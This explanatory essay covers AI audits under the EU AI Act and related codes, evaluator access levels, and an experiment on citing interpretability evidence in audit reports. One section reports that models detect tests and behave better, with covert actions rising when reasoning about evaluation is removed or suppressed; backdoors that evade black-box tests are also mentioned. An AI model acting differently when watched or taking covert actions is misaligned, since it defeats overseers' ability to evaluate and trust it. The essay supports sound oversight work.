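Regulators don't require a complete explanation of a model. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, testing and explanations of individual decisions, but the provisions an auditor would rely on don't mention neurons or layers. A developer who submits a neuron-level finding does so voluntarily, and the auditor has to decide how much it adds to the audit.

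### Four provisions of the AI Act

The Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Its *Annex IV* requires the developer's technical documentation to include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the test results, and any potentially discriminatory impacts. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports.

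The phrase in the list that comes closest to internals is "the relevance of the different parameters". It more likely refers to the factors the designers took into account than to the model's weights, because it directly follows "what the system is designed to optimise for". Engineers also call weights parameters, so a literal reader might expect the developer to explain the weight of 0 on h₂, but nobody could explain the billions of weights in a language model one by one.

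The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. For a credit model, this is the bank. Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help.

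Under *Article 86*, also from the European Commission's text, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

For the credit model, the following information would go a long way towards meeting each provision:

| Provision | Who receives it | Information |
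|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Authorities | The formula, the reason for using the district, and signed test results by ethnic group |
| Article 13 | The bank | Accuracy, known risks, and a warning that the district can stand in for ethnicity |
| Article 14 | Staff who review decisions | Guidance on reading a score and on when to overrule it |
| Article 86 | The refused applicant | How the score affected the decision, and the main reasons for the refusal |

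None of this requires the developer to interpret a neuron. The bank could tell the refused applicant that any one of three changes would have reversed the decision: an income above 3.125 instead of 3, a debt below about 0.92 instead of 1, or an address outside the district. A clerk could find all three by running the model again with different inputs.

"Neuron h₃ contributed −1.5" is also true, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the address is the most important of the three changes, because it could be evidence of indirect discrimination. Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", so it is unclear how much detail a bank will have to give.

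If a developer chooses to include a neuron-level claim in the instructions for a high-risk system, the claim must be correct, because Article 13 requires those instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The sentence "the model ignores ethnicity because the ethnicity neuron has no weight" would not meet that standard for the credit model, even though the weight is zero.

### Later deadlines and new powers

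The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, barely changed these four provisions but postponed most of the duties. Duties for systems in sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit model before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never need an Annex IV file.

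Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant could use the right before December 2027.

The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can question staff during inspections, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to provide access to a system and explanations of it. The amendment doesn't specify the form of these explanations, so the Office could presumably ask for evidence about a particular neuron if a company had relied on that neuron in its defence. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

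The amendment also affects the output tests that a claim about ethnicity needs. An auditor can't compare approval rates by ethnic group without knowing who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The amendment lets developers and deployers use this data to detect bias when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. However, no other party may receive or access the data, and the company must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore have to design the test and let the bank run it.

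### The code for general-purpose models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can manage large-scale risks, such as people losing control of an AI system. The code binds only the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

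The code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, the model's scores for possible next tokens, its written reasoning, and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. The Future of Life Institute applies this list to external evaluators. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research instead cites it as the standard for a company's own evaluators, and asks governments to clarify what access outsiders should get. If Apollo is right, a developer could follow the code and still give an outside evaluator less access than its own staff have.

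The code is also vague about how much access is "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and that the code doesn't explain what each involves. The code is more specific about time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

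In the United States, an Illinois law will require large developers of the most capable models to have independent audits every year from 2028. Six companies have also agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The companies and their auditors will still face the same question of what the auditors may examine.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe correspond to the code's three standards:

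| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box: the evaluator can also see some internals, including neuron activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | A significant jump in capabilities |
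| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: the evaluator can view and change activations and use gradients | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Higher levels also come with more information about training data, safety measures and the company's own tests.

An auditor with AL2 access could check whether h₂ is active for minority applicants and zero for everyone else. Conductance, ablation and activation patching all need AL3, because conductance uses gradients and the other two change activations. If a developer supports a claim with an ablation but gives the auditor only grey-box access, the auditor has to take the result on trust.

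*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access to models. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so black-box results depend heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. An evaluator who can change activations or fine-tune the model may bring out behaviour that ordinary test prompts would miss.

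Developers have a legitimate reason to hesitate to give white-box access, because outsiders can learn trade secrets from a model's internals. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal the size of its hidden layers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk. An evaluator can have white-box access without receiving the weights, by working on site or sending requests to the company's servers. They admit that such arrangements take staff time and that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow for large models.

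### Access is not assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which rates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4.

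An audit can have AL3 access and still provide little assurance. For example, an auditor might have full access to a model's activations but use only the prompts, labels and replacement values that the developer supplied. An audited company may be able to influence what an explanation shows, so the auditor needs to choose at least some of the tests independently.

Conclusions about a model can also go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of a company's governance. They find that model audits provide the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Further training should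 count as such a change for a claim about a neuron or layer, because it can change which layer a trace identifies.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AVERI, which led Brundage and colleagues' work, made a newer argument for white-box access in May 2026. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave better, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. An evaluator who can read a model's written reasoning can look for remarks about being tested, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it there.

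The best evidence that recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on o3. They edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The experiment required permission to edit the reasoning, which outsiders don't normally have, but no access to activations.

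The evidence for unwritten recognition does come from activations. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in writing in only 0.8%. In another analysis, texts from natural language autoencoders showed signs of it 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. These percentages are less certain than the o3 results because nobody knows the true rate.

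In Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. This result supports Apollo's argument more directly than the percentages do, because the intervention changed what the models did. An auditor should still ask for the result of a control edit.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests. It also argues that outsiders should be able to suppress this recognition if the developer does so in its own tests, and that in general they should get the same kinds of access as the company's evaluators. Apollo would benefit commercially from such rules, but equal access seems reasonable anyway, because an outsider can hardly confirm a result that depends on a tool only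 the developer has.

Apollo disagrees with Charnock and colleagues about how far current practice should go. In January, Charnock and colleagues matched "the state of the art" to grey-box access and treated full white-box access as more innovative. By May, Apollo wanted guidelines to include intermediate activations and a way to suppress test recognition in the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues had already noted that the standards may change over time.

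Apollo's argument is about access and relies very little on explanation. An evaluator who suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested can observe whether its behaviour gets worse without knowing what any single neuron does. The credit developer, by contrast, offers an explanation without the access needed to test it. The AuditBench results show that access does not guarantee that an auditor will learn more.

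### Sixty policy passages and ten kinds of evidence

An auditor who obtains internal evidence still has to use it properly in the report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied this with a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. The model received passages from AI laws and policies and had to identify the duties, rights and exceptions in each one, citing evidence for every finding.

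There were 60 passages, and for each one the auditor wrote ten reports with ten different packages of evidence, making 600 reports. Yoo kept the passage, the instructions and the auditor the same each time. The main packages were:

- **Surface evidence:** sentences from the passage that contained the most keywords, such as "obligation" or "risk", with short notes.
- **Internal evidence:** the output of four interpretability tools applied to another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage. It included the labels of active sparse-autoencoder features and next-word predictions from intermediate layers.
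- **Mixed evidence:** both of these together.
- **Shuffled evidence:** internal evidence of the same kinds, but from a different passage. The auditor didn't know about the swap.

As part of the checking, five human reviewers wrote model answers before seeing any reports, then scored the 240 reports based on these four packages on a scale of 1 to 5. The grounding score measures how closely a report's claims are tied to the passage's text. The misuse score measures reliance on weak or irrelevant internal evidence, so lower is better.

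| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Mixed | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal evidence contained 10.13 citations on average, compared with 3.87 for reports with surface evidence, partly because the internal package had about six times as many entries to cite. Their grounding was worse for 53 of the 60 passages and better for none, even though the additional citations made them look better supported.

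The auditor also cited a larger share of the evidence that was easy to read. It cited 93.2% of the available sparse-autoencoder entries, which come with labels such as "transparency" or "accountability", but only 33.9% of the intermediate predictions and 3.1% of the steering results. A readable label can seem relevant to almost any passage about AI policy without supporting a claim about who must do what.

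A separate activation-patching test suggests that some of these labels may explain little. Yoo looked for places in Gemma that affect whether it correctly recognises wording as an obligation. Patching the last token recovered 19.7% of the lost preference for the right answer at layer 7 and 14.3% at layer 8. With a differently worded prompt, no layer passed Yoo's threshold. The test used only six pairs of examples, so it is weak evidence about Gemma, but the reports' broad references to internal concepts had even less evidence to support them.

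### When mixed evidence helped

Mixed evidence gave the best result for usefulness. Compared with surface evidence alone, it improved the score for 17 passages, lowered it for 3 and made no difference for 40. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, contained a duty of confidentiality and a separate right to complain. The auditor concentrated on confidentiality when it had only internal evidence, but covered both when it had mixed evidence.

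Yoo suggests that quotations from the passage kept the auditor's attention on the text, while internal evidence served as a secondary source. This is plausible, but the mixed package was also the largest, with 23 entries on average compared with 3.3 for surface evidence, so extra surface evidence might have helped just as much.

Mixed evidence also didn't prevent legal mistakes. The EU AI Act describes when a system does not count as high-risk, but the auditor's report called such systems low-risk, which is a different claim.

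### Evidence from the wrong passage

The shuffled package is the clearest example of how a report can mislead. Its evidence was about another text, yet the auditor cited it 9.65 times per report, almost as often as the genuine internal evidence. The auditor cited 95.9% of the mismatched sparse-autoencoder entries.

Even so, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could still read the passage. All 39 also misused the evidence, and only three included a warning that it was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were right would have approved all 39. Software that checks citations would have missed the problem too, because every citation pointed to a real entry in the package.

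The experiment put internal evidence at a greater disadvantage than an audit of a model would. The answers were all in the passage, so Gemma's activations could add little. Grounding measures ties to the passage, which favoured the surface package because it consisted largely of sentences from that passage. Reports based on surface evidence were also bound to score low on misuse, since they had no internal evidence to misuse. In an audit of a credit model, the internals would be those of the model under investigation and could be much more relevant.

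The scores call for some caution. On a subset of 20 passages, two reviewers agreed closely about misuse (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about correctness (0.25). All 60 reports based only on internal evidence received a 4 for usefulness, so the scores may partly reflect the type of package rather than the individual report.

The auditor was also a single small model. A stronger one might have detected that evidence about transparency was unrelated to a passage about confidentiality. Yoo did not test human auditors, but the bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that irrelevant details can sway people too.

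An audit firm could use Yoo's shuffled package as a routine check. Before accepting a draft report that cites internal evidence, it could give the report's author, whether a person or an AI system, the same kind of evidence from an unrelated model. If the second report reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the internal evidence was not supporting the conclusion in the first report. That conclusion may still be correct, but the firm would have to justify it from the other evidence in the file.
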